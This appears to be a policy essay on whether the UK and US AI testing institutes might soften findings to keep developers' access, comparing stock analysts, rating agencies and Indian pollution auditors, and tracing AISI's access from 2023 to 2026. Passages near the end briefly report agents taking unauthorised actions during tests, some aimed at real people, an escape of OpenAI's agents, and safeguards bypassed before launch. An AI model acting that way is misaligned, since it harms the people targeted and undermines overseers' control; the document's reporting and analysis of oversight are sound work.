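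A developer chooses whether to end access, rather than doing so with a fixed probability as assumed so far. Withdrawing from testing cannot undo the harm from a report that is already published, so a reprisal benefits the developer only through what it prevents later, either because the tester cannot examine the next model or because other testers become more careful. The developer must weigh this benefit against the loss of free expert help, bad press for refusing government testing, and the chance that legislators will make testing compulsory. If these drawbacks clearly outweigh the benefit, the tester has little to fear, and *q* is close to zero.

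The British government has hinted at legislation several times. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing before release was no longer enough to protect the public. His wording was mild. Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* quotes him as saying that if regulation came to seem helpful, "of course, we will look at it". The headline of IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* made this sound like a warning to companies that fail their tests, which is more than he said. In the same interview Narayan described Britain's access to almost every Western frontier model as "really, really unique". Developers could reasonably conclude that he would be reluctant to put that access at risk.

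By October he was saying "We will legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The inspection clause that ministers tabled the same month makes his statement more credible, but a clause has no legal force while it is before Parliament. In December the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

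American developers have less reason to worry about legislation at home. Senator Mark Warner wanted Congress to set AI safety standards by the end of 2026, but Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* reported in September that many Republicans, following President Trump, were hesitant to involve the federal government.

Not every developer regards legislation as a punishment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an American testing body modelled on FINRA, the private agency that regulates US brokers. The scheme would be voluntary at first, but he expects it to become mandatory, according to The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*. AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic repeated his call for regulation in October. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without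 sending it to AISI. The prospect of a law will not deter a company that sincerely wants one from punishing a candid tester, although such a company probably has less reason to do so.

Publicity and the prospect of legislation mostly deter a developer from openly cutting off an institute's access. They do much less to stop it from delivering a model a week late or with its filters on, because the company can blame engineering delays and a minister would struggle to justify a new law on that basis. If developers retaliate at all, they are therefore more likely to do so in these ways than by refusing access outright, and an institute may become more cautious even while all its agreements remain in place. How much it worries also depends on whether other developers would follow the first one's example, and agreements that bind several developers could affect that.

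### Access dependence and regulatory capture

This kind of worry is usually called regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation works mainly for its benefit. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce people, and Stigler listed four things it may seek: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices.

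His evidence included the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where trucks competed less with trains because rail journeys were long. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

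Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, and a ProMarket essay fifty years later said that he "overclaims". His theory also fits the AI institutes badly. AISI and CAISI cannot coerce anyone, so they cannot offer a developer entry barriers or fixed prices. The most they can offer is a reassuring report. An institute also needs access that only the industry can give, whereas Stigler described industries that want something only the state has.

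Later scholars have widened the idea. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say that capture requires both industry influence on policymakers and a resulting policy outcome against the public interest. They applied this definition to US policy on general-purpose AI through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most of the interviewees were American researchers and think-tank staff. Two had worked in Congress, four were based in the EU or Britain, and none had a current affiliation with a company that develops such models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

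| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: the deference that technical experts and famous executives attract | 7 |
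| Media capture | 7 |

These counts reflect what a small, non-random group of experts considered important, and they do not measure how often any channel changed a policy. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was captured then, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying that it was. Their caution is sensible because people readily allege capture after a disaster. Carpenter and Moss quote a newspaper article that called an American regulator's supposed "rubber stamp" for BP a striking example of capture.

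The table does not list dependence on developers for access. The closest concept in the study's framework is "private threats", by which Wei and colleagues meant coercion of officials. They left it out of their discussion as less relevant to the United States. They also held their interviews months before CAISI signed its first access agreements. They mention doubts about the independence of private auditors and model evaluators, but their findings are not evidence either way on whether a government tester softens its reports to keep its access.

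A developer can influence a tester who fears losing access without doing anything. This sets access dependence apart from lobbying and from revolving doors, where officials move to jobs in the industry or the other way round. Lobbyists have to meet people and make arguments, and often have to register, so the study could cite a count showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023. With access dependence, there may be no meeting to disclose. Revolving doors work through an official's hopes of a better-paid job, so a government can respond by limiting what people do after they leave. Those limits would make no difference to staff who fear losing access but intend to stay for the rest of their careers.

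Rotating staff, a common remedy for capture, would not help much either, since the new people would need the same models from the same companies. It may also make cooperation harder. *Tripartism*, by Ayres and Braithwaite, observes that remedies such as rotation have this effect because the conditions that allow a regulator and a firm to cooperate often allow capture too. Repeated dealings are one such condition. In the model in Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cooperation depends partly on firms caring enough about future encounters with the regulator to give up the short-term gains of evading the rules. Under a voluntary access agreement, the government's tester has to worry about future encounters instead, because the developer can withhold its next model.

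The closest parallel in this literature may be Leaver's (2009) *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, which models public-spirited officials who make worse decisions because they want to avoid criticism. These officials try to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of sight. Leaver tested the model on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. Commissioners who served longer terms reviewed prices more often, and households in their states paid lower bills. This fits her model, and she takes it as evidence against industry capture. Longer terms presumably made complaints easier to ignore. An AI institute's staff might likewise be loyal to the public and still prefer a report that nobody at the developer will complain about, particularly if they believe the next model will be more dangerous and want to be allowed to test it.

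## Evidence from analysts, rating agencies and pollution auditors

Economists and accounting researchers have far better data on other assessors who depend on the organisations they assess than on AI safety institutes. Stock analysts need information from company managers, credit rating agencies need fees from the companies whose debt they rate, and pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat need work from the factories they inspect. The analysts are the most similar to the AI institutes, because a manager who dislikes an analyst's report can withhold access instead of money.

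### Stock analysts and company managers

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether investors should buy or sell the shares. Until 2000, American managers could share some of their inside knowledge of a company's prospects with analysts of their choosing. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, asked whether managers told more to the analysts who recommended their company's shares.

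Chen and Matsumoto could not listen in on private conversations between analysts and companies, so they used the accuracy of analysts' forecasts to infer what the analysts had learned. An analyst who starts to hear more from a company should predict its earnings better, relative to rival analysts, than before. Chen and Matsumoto compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after each recommendation. The study covered roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

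Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations gained more in accuracy than those who issued less favourable ones. Matsumoto listed ways managers can shut out an analyst: barring them from meetings, not returning their calls, cancelling appointments and refusing to take their questions on conference calls. Managers can do all of this without a formal ban. These measures resemble the milder reprisals open to an AI developer, such as delivering a model late.

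Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), a US rule that took effect in October 2000, prohibits listed companies from giving important information to selected analysts before everyone else. After that date, Chen and Matsumoto no longer found the gap in accuracy. This is encouraging, but the later period covers less than two of the study's nearly nine years, so they could have missed a smaller gap. Their method is also indirect, since an analyst who likes a company might work harder on it, although that would not explain why the gap disappeared when the rule took effect.

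The study is good evidence that managers rewarded praise. It does not show whether analysts softened their views to get the reward, which is the question that matters most for the AI institutes. Matsumoto only reasoned that analysts who expected to lose information might be less inclined to publish something negative.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, come closer to showing that analysts bias their forecasts to get better access to managers. They studied analysts who started with an optimistic forecast and turned pessimistic before the company announced its earnings. Managers have reason to like this pattern because the company looks promising early on and then beats expectations. These analysts made more accurate forecasts, and their employers were less likely to fire them. The effect was stronger at companies with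 hard-to-predict earnings, where a manager's help is most useful. It also held whether or not the analyst's firm had an investment banking business, so a wish to win banking fees can't be the whole explanation. Ke and Yu conclude that the results are consistent with analysts seeking access, but they inferred this motive from the pattern and did not observe it directly.

Westphal and Clement (2008) studied favours that executives do for analysts, such as introducing them to a top manager at another company. Withholding favours, or singling an analyst out for disfavour, worked as well as granting them, according to UT Austin's *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007). Westphal and Clement also examined whether retaliation against one analyst deters others from giving negative ratings. An AI institute might likewise become more careful about criticising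 a developer after seeing it cut off another tester.

AISI and CAISI face very similar means of pressure, but their staff have less at stake personally. An analyst whose forecasts get worse can lose clients or a job, whereas the institutes' staff are public servants whose salaries don't depend on a developer's cooperation. But an analyst can follow a different company. There are so few frontier developers that an institute shut out by one of them loses a large part of what it exists to test. The first difference makes softening less likely than among analysts and the second makes it more likely, so the analysts' record makes softening by an institute more plausible but doesn't show how much to expect.

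This case supports a rule against selective access. A developer that gave one approved tester a version with reduced safeguards would have to offer the same version to the others at the same time, so it could no longer punish a single institute for a harsh report by withholding access.

Regulation FD also shows how such a rule can fall short. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, found that brokers who host investor conferences still issue more accurate forecasts than those who don't, and they attribute this to the hosts' access to managers. Managers can favour certain analysts even on a conference call. *Playing Favorites* presents evidence that companies which call disproportionately on bullish analysts tend to perform worse afterwards, which suggests that they had bad news to hide. The rule's longer-run effects are also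 hard to isolate. Chen and Palmon, in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, found that analysts became more even-handed about good and bad news, but the change followed both the 2000 rule and a 2003 legal settlement over analysts' conflicts of interest.

A bigger weakness for AI testing is that such a rule requires only equal treatment, so a developer could comply by giving outside testers nothing before release.

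### Bond ratings when the issuer pays

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers of bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the years between the two switches as a natural experiment.

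One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P began charging issuers too, around 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A recession or a change in the bond market would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it does not easily explain why S&P's rose to match Moody's. Another change at S&P alone around the same time could explain it, and the study examines only this one switch to charging issuers. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose credit quality was lower, where a conflict of interest should be strongest.

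In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

However, a higher rating is not necessarily a lenient one. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that issuers share more information with agencies they pay, and that this information may lead an agency to raise a rating. He found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Similarly, if an AI safety institute with close ties to a developer publishes a mild report, the developer may have swayed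 the institute's judgment, or the developer's engineers may have pointed out a fault in the test that had made the model look more dangerous than it was.

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) provides a way to tell the two explanations apart, at least for loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls past certain points. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- could have cost it about $225,000 a year. The agency's relationship with Disney was the same in both cases, and only Disney's loss from a downgrade differed.

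The agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost it more. A rise of one standard deviation in that cost was associated with a 26% fall in the chance of a downgrade in any quarter. The agencies were even more reluctant to downgrade their most profitable clients. Among companies with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default on a standard measure, the opposite of what one would expect if the agencies were acting on better information. Bonsall may be right about the 1970s, but the agencies do seem to have softened their ratings in this market.

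Developers do not pay AISI or CAISI, so fees cannot lead the institutes to soften their findings. Developers also cannot take their business to a more lenient competitor, as bond issuers can. The record of the rating agencies is still a guide to where softening might occur. The agencies inflated ratings selectively, giving way on the decisions that mattered most to their clients. An institute's reports could likewise look sound on average while its borderline findings on the most commercially important models were too lenient.

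The bond studies support keeping an assessor's income independent of those it assesses, as the institutes' public funding already does. This is a reason not to make developers pay for their own tests, and for AISI not to accept free model credits like those OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity lab. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million a year, might find such an offer hard to turn down.

Changing who pays does not guarantee accuracy, though. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which investor-paid ratings leaned towards the paying clients' positions. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found S&P's issuer-paid ratings stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Governments fund the institutes and have their own reasons to stay on good terms with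 developers.

Promises of impartiality seem to have even less effect. S&P and Moody's renewed their commitment to rating quality when they settled with the US government over their part in the 2008 financial crisis. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the bias, which stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, changing auditors' incentives at some plants and leaving them unchanged at others.

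Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements. These cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, but plants paid only about 24,000 on average for an audit.

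The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the two systems.

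Under the ordinary system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors favoured figures just below the limit, perhaps because a very low one might have attracted attention. The pattern is clearest for particles in the air:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
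| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that it did not eliminate them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work caused much of the false reporting, and that replacing a few dishonest firms would not have fixed it.

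About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at those with assigned auditors. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the result comes from a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

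The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

This evidence does not suggest that AISI or CAISI invents results. Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms in a market where making up a reading was cheaper than taking one. The institutes' staff would not pocket any money saved by skipping a test, and their funding already comes from a central source. Random assignment would be hard to copy with so few testers and developers. It also worked in Gujarat because plants could not legally refuse an audit, and the state could close a plant that failed to submit one or cut off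 its water and electricity. Plants had influence over auditors because they chose who did the audit, whereas an AI developer can decide whether a test happens at all. Assigning testers to AI developers would therefore make sense only if the testers also had a legal right to test.

Back-checks would be much easier to adopt. A second team, with no future dealings with the developer, could repeat a random fifth of an institute's tests, which would have meant about three of the 16 models AISI evaluated in its first year. Repeating a test requires the same version of the model, which the developer might withdraw, but the team could still check the published findings against saved transcripts without new access. The team would probably catch a misreported score or an overly gentle description. It would be less likely to notice that the institute had avoided a test, unless the institute had written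 down its plans beforehand.

Even a candid report may not change what a developer does. Gujarat's dirtiest plants had good reason to clean up once the audits became more accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. AISI and CAISI cannot impose comparable penalties, so any pressure on a developer to act on their findings has to come from elsewhere.

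## The UK institute's access, 2023 to 2026

Britain obtained its first promise of access in June 2023, five months before AISI existed. Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The companies could keep this promise without sharing unreleased models, since priority access could mean access to a model already on sale. The team meant to use this access, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, had barely started. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department had a single AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. A company could have refused access with almost no consequences, and the government could not have tested many models anyway.

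### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, as the taskforce became AISI, Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It said developers had a particular responsibility to test their systems, but it gave no government a right to access their models.

In a separate statement, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. They also recognised that both governments and companies had a role in testing new models before and after release. The statement set no notice period and no penalty for companies that didn't take part. Sunak described it more strongly, as an agreement to test new models before their release, and people later judged the companies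 by his description.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the large developers had still not given AISI a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Hogarth's account the next month was more positive but did not contradict this. He wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed" and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. He did not name the model, and the results AISI published that day came from models already available to the public.

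At a second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deploying them, to publish the frameworks they would use, and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved, if at all. They also promised to consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by outsiders such as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters.

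For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the home government is the US government. An American developer could give its models to CAISI but not to AISI and still say it had kept its word. Britain co-hosted the summit with South Korea, so it helped produce a text that gave its own institute no special status with the companies whose models it most wanted to test.

A week later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons for refusing. This would have put pressure on developers without any new law, but AISI would then have had to ask the same companies for access to their next models after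 ministers had shamed them.

Access had improved by the end of 2024. AISI and its American counterpart had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and both developers had accepted that AISI would publish a report. AISI had also grown considerably, and its first agreements made with CAISI's help covered two companies that had already committed to testing in their home country. It is hard to say how much the Bletchley statement contributed to the improvement.

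### A postponed law and an early release

Labour won the general election of July 2024 having promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said that a bill to make the voluntary testing agreements binding would follow in 2025. Ministers then repeatedly postponed it, and each delay made it a little safer for a company to refuse testing. In a House of Lords debate on AI and national security in June 2026, a peer was still asking about "the promised AI Bill", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

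AISI gained no new powers when it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the science committee that "Security" better described the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The earlier promises were tested a few weeks later, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version without a safety report. Within days it had opened the model to users of its free service. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short report, but it did not say which outside groups had tested the model.

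In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also said that AISI had received the model only after the March release.

Google had the better case on access. In Seoul it had promised to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, which did not require it to give AISI a model by a certain date. The complaint about openness was stronger, because Google had promised to tell the public how it involved outsiders and had not done so by the time people started using the model. Google had clearly fallen short of what Sunak described at Bletchley, but his description did not bind the company.

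*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes civil society's worry that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments through "a novel way to release new models". If a developer can give millions of people access to a model and call it an experiment, the developer can decide when a promise to test before release applies. Google's early launch drew some bad press and, five months later, a critical letter. AISI still got the model, and the government took no action that would deter other companies from doing the same.

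### Washington takes an interest

By May 2026, AISI's access looked secure. According to a Westminster Brief transcript, a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

The following month the US government claimed a larger role in deciding who could see these models. On 2 June the White House published an executive order that provided for US agencies to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner". Participation was voluntary, and the threshold for which models it covered was classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign citizens, wherever they were and including its own employees, from using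 two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate its foreign users from the others, so it cut off every customer. A peer told the House of Lords that the company had been given less than 90 minutes to comply.

AISI had tested both models before their launch, but the order's wording would have covered British officials like other foreigners. Hogarth had announced a San Francisco office in 2024 so that the institute could work "hand in glove" with the Americans, but it would not have helped staff who were not US citizens. The interruption was short, and by July AISI was testing Mythos 5 in the exercise that later went wrong.

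In the same Lords debate, another peer said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay such releases, but the minister did not offer one. Anthropic had been free to proceed after a British warning, but when an American order followed a few days later, it shut down its product within hours.

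Other interventions were less formal. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked a company to limit a model before launch. In August, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations got early access to both companies' models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* noted that the White House called participation voluntary and that CNBC's two sources disagreed.

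### Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The statement about coordination is the best evidence on record that the U.S. government had some influence over who received the model, but it does not establish that anyone in the government told Anthropic to leave out AISI.

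The Financial Times broke the story of AISI's exclusion. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of that story, cites a government source who said that national security officials feared a new trend. According to the source, some people in Whitehall thought Anthropic might have acted at the administration's request, but they had no confirmation. Officials also spoke of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to ITPro. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

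Another possible explanation is that Anthropic withheld its next model as a reprisal, which a tester that depends on developers for access would fear. In early August, AISI had disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during its tests, some of them directed at real people, as The Indian Express reported. Anthropic withheld the model four weeks later.

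Anthropic probably did not withhold Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI for the disclosure. An OpenAI model featured in the same disclosure, yet OpenAI gave AISI its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it that same week. The comparison is imperfect because, by OpenAI's count, its model was responsible for few of the incidents, so OpenAI had less to resent. But Anthropic had also withheld Mythos 5.1 from every other organisation outside the United States, including many that had never published anything about its models. It did not need to turn away its own foreign customers to punish AISI. The American restrictions explain more of what happened, although Anthropic has not publicly given its reasons.

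Parliament had trouble finding out what had happened. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), was a response to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and did not mention Mythos 5.1. Three days later Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, that the request "went unconfirmed until this week", and that AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The delay began well before Anthropic withheld the model, so it reveals little about this episode, but it does suggest that MPs could not count on hearing about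 a lost test from the institute.

On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter with the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He pointed out that he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table.

De Zoete gave a fuller answer in a letter to Byrne that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, as Kelly reported. AISI was therefore in the same position as every other foreign body. De Zoete added that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This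 was a smaller claim than the one ministers made in May, that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment. AISI could test a range of models and still miss several important ones.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, described in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

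The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that the administration had treated every new frontier model this way. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only three weeks earlier, which would be consistent with this account if US agencies had examined Astra first and then let OpenAI share it. Under such a policy, AISI may still get the model, but later. If a developer launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test the model before release, even though nobody has formally refused it access.

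That may already have happened. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly described these launches as a possible second setback for AISI within a month, "if confirmed". The Indian Express later noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

The companies were legally free to refuse the White House's request. But Anthropic had learned in June that a request could quickly become an order. The administration had also designated the company a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military uses of its models, and RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse voluntary access. Britain could offer expert testing and some goodwill, but it had no leverage comparable to an export ban on a company's main product.

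The news came in a week that Burnham had spent at the United Nations in New York, proposing that AISI take a leading role in AI safety. He had met President Trump on 22 September. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the effect of the request and said the two countries were working closely together.

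On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The talks took place at the UN and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles hosted the leading developers. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit called the outcome a reversal of US policy. It credited the first account to The Telegraph, which reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

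"Retain" implies that the government had not lost access, whereas "reversal" implies that a policy had been in force. Narayan's only named example, Gemini 4 Argon, does not settle the matter because it is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement did not list the other models, so it did not establish whether AISI had received the ones that Washington had reportedly told the two companies to hold back, or had finally seen Mythos 5.1.

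Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption warrants the same caution. It matches the time between the British official's confirmation on 25 September and Narayan's speech. The gap would be 41 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, and it may have been longer for that model.

The evidence for the different parts of this story varies a good deal:

| Claim | Who supports it |
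|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office and de Zoete |
| Anthropic left out AISI at Washington's request | Unnamed British officials, who only suspected it |
| The White House asked two developers to make AISI wait | Two unnamed sources in Politico and an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
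| AISI lost early access to further models | Press reports that ministers did not confirm |
| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan, on the record |
| Washington reversed its policy | The Telegraph and Bloomberg; Narayan spoke of retaining access |

The request is fairly well supported, since an official from each government vouched for it and Narayan later described negotiations that would have had little purpose without it. The reason for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 remains the least well supported part of the account.

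When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan warned about the "permanence" of any outcome that depends on someone else's technology, but said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. In his speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he had praised the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833, because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Parliament gave those inspectors the right to enter any working mill. AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no equivalent right, so it can test unreleased models only when developers agree.

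### Consent from the developer and from its home government

Until 2026, AISI's access could reasonably be seen as a matter between the institute and each company. Google alone, for example, decided when AISI would get Gemini 2.5 Pro. The events of 2026 showed that a developer's consent is necessary but may not be enough, because the developer's home government can also refuse access. The 2024 Seoul commitments had partly reflected this by naming home governments separately.

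Publicity and the threat of British legislation have some effect on a company that refuses access, but they are unlikely to sway the White House when it refuses. Diplomacy seems to have worked in the autumn, which means AISI's access depends on the general state of relations between London and Washington. A dispute over trade or defence could interrupt testing even if AISI were on excellent terms with every developer.

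It also gives the institute a second party to avoid offending. AISI might hesitate to publish a finding that the US government would dislike, such as that an American model can break into a widely used American system. The administration's stated concern was the security of US systems, so any pressure from it would probably affect what AISI publishes and when. No source has described such pressure, and none of AISI's known reports shows that it gave way to any. But anyone who checks only whether AISI softens its findings for companies could miss softening for the US government.

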